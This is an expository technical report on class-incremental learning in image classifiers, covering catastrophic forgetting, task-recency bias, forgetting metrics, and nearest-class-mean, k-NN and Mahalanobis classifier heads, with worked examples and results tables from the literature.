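# Prototype and non-parametric classifiers in incremental learning, and the forgetting they leave in the features

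## Learning new classes in sequence, and how forgetting is measured

In class-incremental learning, a classifier learns its classes in stages. At each stage it trains on a group of new classes, usually without the data from earlier stages, and afterwards it has to tell apart every class it has learned so far. With ordinary training, neural networks lose most of their accuracy on old classes while learning new ones. Researchers have known about this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s.

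Part of the forgetting comes from the network's output layer, which favours the classes it learned last. Many methods therefore drop that layer at test time and compare an image's features with stored information about each class, in the simplest case the average features of the class's training images. But the rest of the network keeps changing, so the stored averages go out of date.

The reasons for learning in stages are practical. *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a survey with a large set of experiments, points to robots that cannot store everything they record, medical data that may be illegal to keep, and the resources needed to retrain a large network whenever new data arrives.

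### Feature extractor and head

An image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor $f$ turns an input $x$ into a vector of numbers, the features of that input. The head turns the feature vector into a class prediction. In the standard design the head is linear: each class $k$ has a weight vector $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$, and its score, or logit, is

$$o_k(x) = w_k^\top f(x) + b_k .$$

The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities,

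$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{o_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{o_j(x)}} ,$$

where the sum runs over all classes, and the network predicts the class with the highest one. Training adjusts the head and the extractor together, by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_y(x)$, where $y$ is the true class. The loss is small when the true class has a probability close to one.

Yu, Twardowski and colleagues (2020) point out in *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* that a head of this kind needs new output weights for every new class, and that those weights train at a different time from the old ones.

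### The class-incremental setting

CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, can be split into ten groups of ten classes. Each group, together with the training stage in which the network learns it, is a task. During the fourth task, the network trains only on classes 31 to 40. It is then tested on images from classes 1 to 40, without being given the task each image came from. When the task is given, the problem is called task-incremental learning, which is much easier because the network only has to choose among ten classes. Most work on the harder problem allows many passes over the current task's data, while the stricter online version allows one.

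Some methods keep a few old training images, called exemplars, and mix them into later training. Masana and colleagues use either a fixed memory of 2,000 images or a growing one of 20 per class. On CIFAR-100 the two memories end up the same size, but after the first task the fixed one holds 200 images per class. Exemplar-free methods store no images, though they may store summaries such as class means.

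In the ten-task case, Masana and colleagues trained a network with no protection against forgetting, a baseline known as finetuning. Its score fell from 80.7% after the first task to 7.9% after the tenth. A network that predicts only the last ten classes cannot score above 10%, so 7.9% is about what one would expect from a network that handles the newest classes well and almost never predicts an old one. The survey's confusion matrices show that pattern. A memory of 2,000 exemplars raised the final score to 37.9%. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (Khawand and Colliaux, 2026) reports the same collapse in the online setting with twenty tasks of five classes, where a network that predicts only the newest classes cannot score above 5%. Finetuning reached 3.7%, against 49.7% for a network trained repeatedly on all the data together.

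### Why a trained output layer favours recent classes

The tendency to predict recently learned classes too often is task-recency bias. Its origin is visible in the gradient of the loss, which Guo, Liu and Zhao (2023), in *Dealing with Cross-Task Class Discrimination in Online Continual Learning*, write out for a single training image of class $y$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_c} = p_c \quad \text{for every other class } c .$$

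Gradient descent moves against the gradient. The first expression is negative, so the score of the true class goes up. The second is positive, so every other score goes down.

When the training data includes all classes, these updates even out because each class is sometimes the true one. They don't even out in the second task of the running example, where every image belongs to classes 11 to 20 and classes 1 to 10 appear only as wrong answers. Suppose an image of class 11 arrives while the network still gives class 11 a probability of 0.05 and class 3 a probability of 0.60. The gradients for their biases are −0.95 and +0.60. With a learning rate of 0.1, the bias of class 11 rises by 0.095 and that of class 3 falls by 0.06. The bias of class 3 keeps falling throughout the task, by smaller amounts as its probability shrinks.

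Each training step also changes the weight vectors, adding a positive multiple of the image's feature vector to $w_y$ and subtracting one from every other $w_c$. *PCR* (2023) adds that features are usually non-negative, because they come out of a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If an image from an old class, say class 3, also has non-negative features, then subtracting a non-negative vector from $w_3$ can only lower the image's score for class 3 or leave it unchanged. Training on new classes therefore lowers the old classes' scores on old images as well as on new ones.

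That argument assumes fixed features, but features change during real training. Dai, Roongjirarat and Ye (2026), in *Beyond Class Marginals*, study a linear head trained with exemplars and show that each training step pushes down the bias of any class missing from both the new and the replayed images. They do not conclude that all of that class's scores must fall, because the same step also changes the shared features, and momentum and weight decay have their own effects.

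One fix is to compute the softmax over only the current task's classes, which leaves the old classes' output weights unchanged. When Masana and colleagues tried this, the final score rose from 7.9% to 10.1%. The gain is small partly because training never compares an old class with a new one, so their scores may not be on the same scale. Guo and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from forgetting, because without old data the network cannot learn the boundary between old and new classes, even if it remembers each task perfectly.

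Exemplars supply the missing comparison, but only in small amounts. Guo and colleagues trained on batches of ten new and ten replayed images. By the tenth task of the running example, a batch contains on average one image of each new class and about 0.11 of each old class. The downward gradients on the old classes then outweigh the upward ones. Equalising the number of images per class did not fully correct the imbalance, because the network had already fitted the replayed images repeatedly and still learned mostly from the new ones.

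How well a network recognises an old class depends on when the class was learned, as well as on how many images it has. In *Temporal Imbalance of Positive and Negative Supervision in Class-Incremental Learning*, Ma and Zhu (2026) compared old classes with equal numbers of images in the final task. The network still did worse on the classes it had learned earlier, with higher precision but lower recall, meaning that it seldom predicted them but was usually right when it did. They argue that class imbalance alone cannot explain this, and their evidence seems to support that.

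The bias toward recent classes is visible in the head's parameters. Masana and colleagues found larger weight norms and bias terms for the latest tasks, even with 2,000 exemplars. The bias can also arise when the feature extractor does not change. Xu and Krawczyk (2026), in *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, prove that if the features are fixed and each old class has far fewer replayed samples than each new class has real ones, the probability that a softmax head gives to an old class on its own images tends to zero as tasks accumulate. The theorem describes a limit under extreme imbalance, so it does not give that probability after, for example, ten tasks.

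*STABLE* (Li, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) tested L2P, a method that adapts a pre-trained network through small learned inputs called prompts, on a sequence of 100 tasks. L2P scored 34.4% with its own linear head and 68.6% with a head based on class means.

Task-recency bias is only one of several causes of forgetting, and using a different classifier head does not remove the others that Masana and colleagues list. The network's weights and activations change as it learns new tasks, which includes the feature drift that makes stored class means wrong. Classes from different tasks also never train together, so the extractor may never learn features that separate them.

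### Accuracy and forgetting as numbers

Let $a_{t,k}$ be the accuracy on the test images of task $k$ after training on task $t$, with the network choosing among all classes learned so far. Here is an invented example, with accuracies in per cent for three tasks of equal size.

| | Task 1 images | Task 2 images | Task 3 images | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 90 | – | – | 90 |
| After task 2 | 62 | 88 | – | 75 |
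| After task 3 | 45 | 51 | 84 | 60 |

Last accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, accuracy over all classes once training has finished:

$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} a_{T,k} = \frac{45+51+84}{3} = 60 .$$

Average incremental accuracy is the mean of that quantity over all stages, the right-hand column of the table:

$$\bar A = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t = \frac{90+75+60}{3} = 75 .$$

Average forgetting takes each task's best accuracy at any stage, subtracts its final accuracy, and averages over every task except the last:

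$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{t} a_{t,k} - a_{T,k}\Big) = \frac{(90-45)+(88-51)}{2} = 41 .$$

The last task is left out because, as the survey *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) notes, the network has had no chance to forget it. When tasks differ in size, authors usually weight each task by its number of classes.

Names and formulas vary enough between papers to mislead a reader who compares tables. Yu and colleagues use "average incremental accuracy" for what this report calls last accuracy, so in the example they would report 60 under a name that elsewhere means 75. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (Xu and Krawczyk, 2026) averages forgetting over all tasks including the last, which turns 41 into 27.3. With ten equal tasks, this lowers the figure by only a tenth. The choice between last accuracy and average incremental accuracy matters more. In the same paper, Learning without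 Forgetting, an early method that penalises changes in a network's outputs, has a last accuracy of 31.9% on ten-task CIFAR-100 and an average incremental accuracy of 51.8%. The second figure is higher because it includes the early stages, when there was little to forget.

Forgetting is the least reliable of the three measures. The network chooses among ten classes after the first task and among a hundred after the tenth, so its accuracy on the first ten classes would normally fall even if it had lost nothing. *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning* (2021) raises this objection and proposes measures based on the cumulative problem instead. Masana and colleagues prefer accuracy as their main measure for the same reason.

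A forgetting score is informative only alongside final accuracy, because low forgetting can also mean that a method learned little. On a 50-task sequence of difficult images, Li and colleagues recorded the lowest forgetting, 7.6 points, for the prompt method DualPrompt, whose final accuracy was 19.4%. Their own method had 12.1 points of forgetting and a final accuracy of 62.3%.

### Benchmarks and starting points

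Five image datasets are common in this literature. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels in 100 classes. TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with about 130,000 training images at 224 by 224 pixels. CUB-200 contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with only about 30 training images per species. ImageNet-R consists of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and is often split into ten tasks of 20 classes.

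How classes are divided into tasks affects what an experiment tests. Some experiments put half the classes in the first task, which gives the feature extractor a much better start than a first task of ten classes would.

A bigger difference is whether the network starts from random weights or from weights already trained on a large dataset. Masana and colleagues include only methods that start from random weights, on the grounds that pre-training brings in knowledge of classes from outside the sequence. A network trained from scratch builds its features from the first few classes and rebuilds them as others arrive, so they change a great deal. A pre-trained network already has useful features, and Xu and Krawczyk observe that practitioners usually give it a very low learning rate, which keeps the change small. In their ten-task experiments, forgetting ranged from 13.5 to 34.8 points across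 seven methods on CIFAR-100 from scratch, and from 10.7 to 16.5 points on CUB-200 with pre-training. The datasets also differ, so pre-training may not account for the whole gap.

Scores from networks trained from scratch and scores from pre-trained networks do not belong in one ranking. The best of the twelve methods that Xu and Krawczyk trained from scratch had a last accuracy of 50.6% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. Li and colleagues reached 88.8% on the same images split into fifty tasks, which should be harder. They froze a large pre-trained network and trained a small set of added weights, limiting how far those weights could move. Without the limit, the same network with the same class-mean head finished at 1.3%. Pre-training makes it easier to keep the features stable, but later training can still ruin them.

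## Classifying by the nearest class mean instead of a trained output layer

The nearest-class-mean (NCM) classifier is a head with no weights to train. It stores one vector per class, the mean of the features of that class's training images, and assigns a new image to the class whose mean is closest. That vector is the class's prototype. If class $c$ has $n_c$ training images,

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat y(x) = \arg\min_c \,\lVert f(x)-\mu_c\rVert .$$

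In an invented example with two features instead of the usual hundreds, three training images of class 3 have features (4, 1), (3, 0) and (2, 2), so the prototype of class 3 is (3, 1). Class 11 arrives in a later task with features (1, 1), (0, 3) and (2, 2), so its prototype is (1, 2). Adding class 11 takes one pass over its images and doesn't change the prototype of class 3. A test image with features (2, 1) is at squared distance 1 from class 3 and 2 from class 11, so the prediction is class 3. The images don't have to be in memory together, since a running sum and a count per class are enough to compute the mean.

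The mean is a natural choice of prototype because it minimizes the total squared distance to the class's features, as Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) point out in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. They also show that classifying by the nearest mean assumes each class forms a round Gaussian cloud, all the clouds have the same width, and all classes are equally common. Real classes are rarely that regular, so some heads store more than a mean.

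### Euclidean and cosine versions

Many implementations replace the distance with cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores lengths:

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_c \frac{\mu_c^\top f(x)}{\lVert\mu_c\rVert\,\lVert f(x)\rVert} .$$

The two versions can disagree. Halving the features of the test image above, from (2, 1) to (1, 0.5), changes the squared distances to 4.25 for class 3 and 2.25 for class 11, so the Euclidean prediction switches to class 11. The cosines stay at 0.99 and 0.80, so the cosine prediction is still class 3. Which answer is better depends on whether the length of a feature vector carries information about the class.

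Classifying by distance and classifying by cosine give the same result if every feature vector and prototype is first scaled to length one. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so the nearest prototype is also the one with the highest cosine.

Snell and colleagues found Euclidean distance much better than cosine when a network had to recognise new classes from one or five images each. They suspect this is because the mean is the best summary of a class under squared Euclidean distance but not under cosine distance. But they trained their networks with the same distance they used at test time. In incremental learning, the network has usually been trained with a different loss before the NCM head is added, so the result may not carry over.

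### NCM is a linear classifier with tied weights

Expanding the squared distance gives

$$\lVert f(x)-\mu_c\rVert^2 = \lVert f(x)\rVert^2 - 2\,\mu_c^\top f(x) + \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the same for every class and cannot affect which class is nearest. Dropping it and multiplying the rest by $-\tfrac12$ turns the smallest distance into the largest score:

$$s_c(x) = \mu_c^\top f(x) - \tfrac12\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2 .$$

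This rule is the linear head from the previous section, with weight vector $w_c=\mu_c$ and bias $b_c=-\tfrac12\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$. In the example, the image at (2, 1) scores 7 − 5 = 2 for class 3 and 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 for class 11. The difference of 0.5 is half the difference between the squared distances. Snell and colleagues write the same rule with weight $2\mu_c$ and bias $-\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$, which doubles every score without changing any prediction.

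A learned linear head can therefore draw any boundary that NCM can, so the best linear head for a given set of features is at least as accurate. Mensink, Verbeek and colleagues (2013) point out in *Distance-Based Image Classification* that training $w_c$ and $b_c$ freely, without NCM's restrictions, gives ordinary logistic regression, which is a linear head with a softmax. If NCM does better after a sequence of tasks, it must be because sequential training finds a poor linear head.

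That happens because each training image of class 11 pushes down the weights and bias of class 3, as the gradients in the previous section show. Under NCM, the same image enters only the mean of class 11, so the weight and bias of class 3 depend only on images of class 3. Having more images makes the estimate of a class's mean more precise, but does not raise or lower the class's score. In the Euclidean version, a long weight vector alone does not give a class an advantage either, because a longer mean also makes the bias more negative.

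So NCM removes one cause of forgetting, in which training on new classes pushes down the output weights and biases of old ones. Other causes remain, including the feature drift that makes stored prototypes outdated. Most methods also still train the feature extractor through an ordinary output layer and set that layer aside only at test time, so its unbalanced gradients still shape the features.

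### From fixed features to iCaRL

Mensink and colleagues did not face feature drift because they used Fisher vectors, image descriptors computed by a fixed procedure. A class mean therefore stayed correct once they had calculated it. They wanted to add classes to a large image collection without retraining, and tested the idea on 1,000 ImageNet classes. They measured top-5 error, the share of images whose true class is missing from the classifier's five highest-ranked classes.

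Plain Euclidean NCM had an error of 68.0%, against 38.2% for linear classifiers trained separately for each class. Mensink and colleagues then learned a matrix $W$, shared by all classes, and measured distances between $Wf(x)$ and $W\mu_c$, which reduced the error to 37.0%. The classifier is still linear, with weight $W^\top W\mu_c$ and bias $-\tfrac12\lVert W\mu_c\rVert^2$, and a new class still needs only its mean. When they learned $W$ on 800 classes and added the other 200 by averaging, the error on images of the added classes was 40.0%, compared with 36.5% when they learned $W$ on all 1,000. The error levelled off at about 100 images per class.

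For a collection of about 10,000 classes and a larger set of features, computing the class means took 48 minutes of processor time, while training the separate linear classifiers took 280 days. Classifying by the nearest mean was less accurate, with the top guess wrong for 86.1% of images, compared with 78.1% for the linear classifiers.

These experiments show how much NCM depends on a feature space in which distance reflects class. A deep network can learn such a space, but its features change during training. In 2017, Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues adapted NCM to changing features in *iCaRL*. They objected that the usual output layer's weights are "decoupled" from the feature extractor: whenever the extractor changes, every weight vector should change too, but nothing ensures that the old ones do.

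Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning*, measured this separation directly. For each class, they centred the output weights and the mean feature vector, then took one minus the cosine between them, so zero indicates perfect alignment. Over 30 tasks built from scrambled images of handwritten digits, the misalignment grew under all four training methods they tried. It grew most under plain gradient descent, because the gradient came only from the new task and nothing realigned the output weights with the shifted class means. It levelled off early with a penalty on large weights or with regular replacement of little-used units. A convolutional network on TinyImageNet largely avoided the misalignment under either of these methods or under distillation, which penalises departures from the previous network's outputs.

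An NCM head with up-to-date means has zero misalignment because its weights are the means. Misalignment can't be used as a measure of forgetting, however, because in these experiments it was highest in networks trained on all tasks together, which had no earlier tasks to forget. The tests also supplied the task of each image, so they don't show how much misalignment lowers accuracy in class-incremental learning.

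iCaRL stores images, called exemplars, to keep its class means up to date. It keeps a fixed total, 2,000 in the CIFAR-100 experiments, divided equally among the classes seen so far. When a task arrives, the network trains on the new images and the exemplars together, with distillation to preserve its outputs for old classes. iCaRL then discards some old exemplars to make room for new ones. To classify an image, it passes all the exemplars through the current extractor, averages their features by class, and picks the class whose mean is nearest to the image's features, with all vectors scaled to length one. Test images and exemplars go through the same extractor, so the class means change whenever the features do. Storing the exemplars' features instead would save space, but Rebuffi and colleagues note that they would become outdated.

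Computing each prototype from stored exemplars introduces sampling error. By the end of CIFAR-100, each prototype is the average of 20 of the class's 500 images. If those 20 were a random sample, the expected squared distance between their average and the true class mean would be roughly the total variance of the class's features divided by the number of images sampled. Going from 200 exemplars per class to 20 would then make the squared error about ten times as large and the typical distance about three times as large.

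iCaRL reduces the error by choosing exemplars with a procedure called herding. It picks images one at a time, each time taking the one that brings the average of the chosen images closest to the mean of the whole class. The order also serves as a ranking, so when a class has to give up exemplars, iCaRL drops them from the end of the list. But the selection uses the features of the moment, and after more training the chosen images may no longer average out to the class mean.

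To measure how much accuracy is lost by estimating class means from stored exemplars, Rebuffi and colleagues recomputed the means from all the training data, which a real incremental learner could not do. Average incremental accuracy rose from 57.0% to 59.3% with two classes per task, and from 64.1% to 64.5% with ten. These averages include early stages, when each class still had hundreds of exemplars, so they probably understate the loss at the end of the sequence.

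### Changing only the head

The cleanest test of a nearest-class-mean (NCM) head is to train a network once and classify with both the NCM head and the network's own trained output layer. Rebuffi and colleagues did this on CIFAR-100 and also trained a version without distillation. The table gives average incremental accuracy in per cent.

| Classes per task | Output layer, with distillation | Exemplar means, with distillation | Output layer, no distillation | Exemplar means, no distillation |
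|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.6 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 57.6 |
| 5 | 50.9 | 61.2 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 64.1 | 58.1 | 59.9 |
| 20 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| 50 | 68.2 | 68.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 |

Exemplar means classify more accurately than the output layer in every row. With distillation, their lead is 20.4 points over 50 small tasks but only 0.4 over two large ones, and Rebuffi and colleagues conclude that the class-mean rule helps most when the features change many times. The results without distillation fit that conclusion less well, since the lead is 0.6 points over 50 tasks and 3.8 over two. Much of the 20.4-point lead seems to come from distillation damaging the output layer that the class means replace, as it lowered that layer's accuracy from 57.0% to 36.6% in long sequences.

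Mai, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Contrastive Replay*, made the same swap in the online setting. They took five methods that keep a memory of old images and replaced the softmax head with class means computed from that memory. Accuracy rose for all five, on three datasets and at three memory sizes. For basic experience replay, which mixes randomly chosen stored images into training, final accuracy on ten-task CIFAR-100 rose from 11.2% to 16.8% with 1,000 stored images, from 14.6% to 20.9% with 2,000, and from 21.0% to 28.3% with 5,000.

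The gain was smaller where the memory covered the classes unevenly. One of the five methods, GSS, chooses images to store so that their gradients vary, and sometimes keeps few or none from a class. With 1,000 stored images, it improved only from 10.6% to 13.2%. A class with no stored images has no prototype, so poor coverage of the classes limits an NCM head's accuracy.

Mai and colleagues went on to change the training loss, on the grounds that cross-entropy does not necessarily gather each class into a tight cluster. Supervised Contrastive Replay (SCR) trains on batches of new and stored images, together with a randomly altered copy of each. A small extra network turns the features of image $i$ into a unit vector $z_i$, and the loss is

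$$L = -\sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i^\top z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{j\ne i} e^{z_i^\top z_j/\tau}} ,$$

where $P(i)$ contains the other images of the same class in the batch and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 0.1. The loss falls when images of one class move closer together relative to everything else in the batch. All the comparisons are between images, so even during training there are no class weights for new images to push down. At test time SCR discards the extra network and computes prototypes from the features of the stored images.

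SCR reached 26.6%, 32.8% and 37.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the three memory sizes. The best of the other methods with NCM heads reached 22.0%, 25.2% and 29.6%. Better-clustered features therefore raised accuracy about as much as switching to NCM heads had. SCR still predicted recent classes slightly too often, which suggests that the output layer is not the only source of task-recency bias. Its accuracy was also well below the 49.6% reached by a network trained repeatedly on all the data.

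When training on a new task begins, accuracy on old classes often drops sharply and then partly recovers. This is called the stability gap, and final accuracy doesn't show it. In *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024) trained networks with 2,000 randomly chosen exemplars and tested them after every pass over the data to find out which part of the network causes the gap. They measured it as the largest fraction of an old task's accuracy lost during the next task. A fall from 60% to 15% would count as 75%, even if accuracy later recovered.

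They compared three heads on the same trained network: the trained linear head, class means from exemplars, and oracle prototypes, which are class means recomputed from all the training data with the current extractor. These are the results on ten-task CIFAR-100, in per cent.

| Head | Final accuracy | Stability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained linear head | 21.0 | 63.0 |
| Means of exemplars | 31.1 | 25.4 |
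| Oracle prototypes | 36.1 | 22.8 |

Most of the sudden drop disappears when NCM replaces the linear head, even though the features are identical. Changes in the features could account for at most the drop that remains with the oracle. Training the new output weights alone for a few passes before unfreezing the rest of the network did not help the linear head. When the network could train on all old data throughout, the two heads had similar average accuracy. NCM therefore has an advantage when old classes have little data, but it is not a better classifier in general.

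The table also gives a better idea of how much small exemplar sets reduce accuracy. Oracle prototypes score 5 points higher than exemplar means here, and 3.5 to just over 6 points higher across the four splits of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 that Łapacz and colleagues tried. These gaps are far larger than the 0.4 points in the iCaRL experiment with ten classes per task. The newer figures were measured at the end of training, when exemplars are scarcest, and the exemplars were chosen at random instead of by herding.

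With pre-trained networks and ten exemplars per class, the gain from changing the head was 2.4 points on ten tasks of bird species and 9.7 points on ten tasks of aircraft models. Łapacz and colleagues analyzed only training with exemplars and left exemplar-free methods for later work.

The STABLE paper fills part of that gap. Li and colleagues compared an NCM head with the original linear head in three exemplar-free methods that adapt a large pre-trained network. L2P and DualPrompt train prompts, and InfLoRA trains small additions to the network's weight matrices. The NCM head computes each class mean once, while that class's images are available. It uses cosine similarity after covariance whitening, which rescales the features so that they vary equally in every direction. The figures are final accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs.

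| Sequence | Method | Linear head | Whitened NCM head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, 100 tasks | L2P | 34.43 | 68.60 |
| | DualPrompt | 27.44 | 70.39 |
| | InfLoRA | 38.90 | 72.54 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 tasks | L2P | 63.72 | 85.32 |
| | DualPrompt | 68.63 | 86.25 |
| | InfLoRA | 58.13 | 84.93 |

The gains range from 18 to 43 points, much larger than in the older experiments. They also change the ranking of the methods. On ImageNet-R, DualPrompt is 7 points behind L2P with the linear heads but almost 2 points ahead with the NCM heads, so a comparison that uses each method's own head may reflect the heads more than the features.

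Li and colleagues observe that the gap is wider on the longer sequence, as expected if task-recency bias grows with the number of tasks. However, the two sequences use different images, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of length. When Łapacz and colleagues doubled the number of tasks on the same images, the gain increased only slightly, from 9.7 to 10.1 points on CIFAR-100 and from 11.7 to 12.6 on ImageNet-100.

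Old prototypes work here because these three methods keep the pre-trained network's features fairly stable. Without such protection, the same NCM head scored 0.66% on the 100-task sequence, a collapse like the one the previous section described on CIFAR-100.

The two heads in the table also differ in two ways, since the new one both replaces trained weights with means and whitens the features. On the fixed features of Mensink and colleagues, whitening with the inverse covariance cut the error of plain NCM from 68.0% to 43.8% without training the metric. Modern pre-trained features may benefit less, but some of the gain in the STABLE comparison probably comes from the covariance rather than the means.

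## Heads that store neighbours, covariances or regression statistics

An NCM head stores only the mean of each class's features, so it can't distinguish a compact class from one that is stretched or split into separate clusters if their means coincide. Other heads keep more information by storing every feature vector, the covariance of each class's features, or sums that determine a linear classifier exactly. Like class means, all of these go out of date if the extractor is trained further.

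### Storing every feature vector

A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) head stores the features and label of every training image. Learning a new class means passing its images through the extractor and adding the results to the store. To classify an image, the head finds the $k$ stored vectors closest to the image's features and lets them vote. Bekal, Pujari and Kelly (2025), in *Continual Learning with Query-Only Attention*, describe a weighted version in which closer neighbours count for more. For classification, the score of class $c$ is

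$$s_c(x)=\sum_{\substack{i\in N_k(x)\\ y_i=c}} w_i(x), \qquad w_i(x)=\frac{1}{\lVert f(x)-f(x_i)\rVert}\quad\text{or}\quad w_i(x)=e^{-\alpha\lVert f(x)-f(x_i)\rVert},$$

where $N_k(x)$ contains the $k$ nearest neighbours. Equal weights give a plain majority vote. As Bekal and colleagues point out, the rule has no trained parameters, so later training has nothing to overwrite.

A class of telephones might contain both desk phones and mobile phones. Suppose its training images have features (0, 0), (0, 1), (6, 0) and (6, 1). Their mean, (3, 0.5), lies in a region where the class has no images. A second class has images at (2, 0) and (2, 1), with mean (2, 0.5). A new telephone at (0, 0.5) is at distance 3 from its own class mean and 2 from the other, so NCM misclassifies it. With $k=3$, its nearest neighbours are two telephones at distance 0.5 and one image of the other class at 2.06. The inverse-distance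 vote is 4 to 0.49 in favour of telephones.

Prabhu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint*, tested k-NN on two long streams of photographs. One had 580,000 pictures of 10,788 landmarks, and the other had 39 million pictures, each labelled with one of 712 places. They froze a convolutional network pre-trained on ImageNet, compressed its features to 256 numbers with a small network trained beforehand, and stored the compressed features of every image that arrived. The alternatives, including NCM and the shared-covariance head described below, used the same features. When predicting each image's label before it was revealed, k-NN beat the best alternative by about 10 points on landmarks and 20 on places. On held-out images at the end, it led by about 20 points on both streams. The other heads fell to chance level on places.

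Prabhu and colleagues attribute the lead to what they call consistency, meaning that an image seen again gets its stored label back. This is guaranteed only if $k$ is 1 or an exact match outweighs all other neighbours, since a majority vote can overrule the stored label. On places, the lead may come at least as much from classes that form several clusters. Photographs from one region can show beaches, streets or meals, which no single mean describes well. The images also arrived in order of upload, so classes could recur, unlike in class-incremental learning with separate tasks.

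Memory use grows with every image. At 256 features in 32-bit numbers, 39 million images take about 40 GB. Searching them is fast because an approximate index compares the new image with a few hundred stored vectors instead of all of them. A lookup among 40 million took less than 10 milliseconds, no longer than extracting the features on the same kind of processor.

k-NN also does not always make the best use of a given set of features. In *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023), k-NN replaced linear classifiers as a way to measure what features retain, and the trends were the same but the accuracies lower. The vote is sensitive to class sizes too. A class with many stored images fills its part of feature space more densely, so it tends to win votes near a boundary. NCM does not have this problem.

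### One covariance matrix per class

A covariance matrix summarises the shape of a class without keeping its images:

$$\Sigma_c=\frac{1}{n_c-1}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(f(x_i)-\mu_c)(f(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top .$$

Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries show how pairs of features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an image to class $c$ is

$$d_c^2(x)=(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c).$$

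Inverting $\Sigma_c$ gives less weight to displacements in directions where the class varies a lot. Replacing $\Sigma_c$ with the identity matrix gives ordinary Euclidean distance.

The two distances can disagree even on the small example from the previous section. Class 3 had training images at (4, 1), (3, 0) and (2, 2), and class 11 at (1, 1), (0, 3) and (2, 2), with means (3, 1) and (1, 2). Both classes have the same covariance matrix,

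$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5\\-0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\frac{4}{3}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A test image at (1.5, 0) is at squared Euclidean distance 3.25 from class 3 and 4.25 from class 11, so NCM chooses class 3. The squared Mahalanobis distances are 6.33 and 4.33, so using them changes the choice to class 11. In both classes, one feature tends to be high when the other is low. The image fits that pattern in class 11, where one of its features is above the class mean and the other below, but not in class 3, where both are below.

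In *FeCAM*, Goswami, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that this matters particularly for classes the extractor never trained on. They trained a network on half the classes of CIFAR-100 and froze it. Euclidean distance worked well on those classes, but the features of the other half were more spread out and less evenly shaped, and Mahalanobis distance classified them much more accurately. FeCAM stores a mean and a covariance for each class and assigns an image to the class at the smallest Mahalanobis distance. Adding a class doesn't change the means and covariances of the old ones.

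The plain formula works badly, for reasons that explain FeCAM's three adjustments. The deviations of $n$ images from their mean span at most $n-1$ directions. A CIFAR-100 class has 500 images and the network 512 features, so the covariance has no inverse. FeCAM fixes this by shrinkage, adding a multiple of the average variance $V_1$ to the diagonal and of the average covariance $V_2$ to the other entries:

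$$\Sigma_c^{s}=\Sigma_c+\gamma_1V_1I+\gamma_2V_2(\mathbf{1}-I),$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a matrix of ones. Goswami and colleagues set both $\gamma$ values to 1 for ordinary training sets and to 100 when each new class had only five images.

Widely spread classes cause a different problem, because Mahalanobis distance alone favours them. Suppose that on a single feature, class A has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and class B has mean 10 and standard deviation 10. A test value of 2 has squared Mahalanobis distance 4 from A and only 0.64 from B, yet under Gaussian distributions the value is nearly twice as likely in A. A full Gaussian classifier corrects for this by subtracting $\tfrac12\log|\Sigma_c|$ from each class's score, where $|\Sigma_c|$ is the determinant of the class covariance. FeCAM omits that term, so its rule is the optimal Gaussian classifier only when the determinants are equal.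 It instead divides each entry $\Sigma_c(i,j)$ by the standard deviations of features $i$ and $j$, which sets every variance to 1 and keeps only the correlations. The squared distances here become 4 and 64, so the value is assigned to A.

The third adjustment takes the square root of every feature before any other computation, which makes skewed distributions more symmetric. Goswami and colleagues skipped it for vision transformers because those models' features can be negative.

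Their 2023 ablation shows how much the adjustments affect accuracy. The figures are percentage accuracies after the final task, where the first task has 50 classes and the five that follow have ten each.

| Distance | Adjustments | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | none | 51.6 | 60.0 |
| Euclidean | square root | 54.4 | 66.2 |
| Mahalanobis | none | 14.6 | 33.5 |
| Mahalanobis | shrinkage | 44.6 | 39.9 |
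| Mahalanobis | square root, shrinkage | 52.1 | 56.5 |
| Mahalanobis | square root, shrinkage, normalization | 62.1 | 70.9 |

Without normalization, Mahalanobis distance does worse than Euclidean distance on the same square-rooted features. The covariance helps only when the distances to different classes are on a comparable scale.

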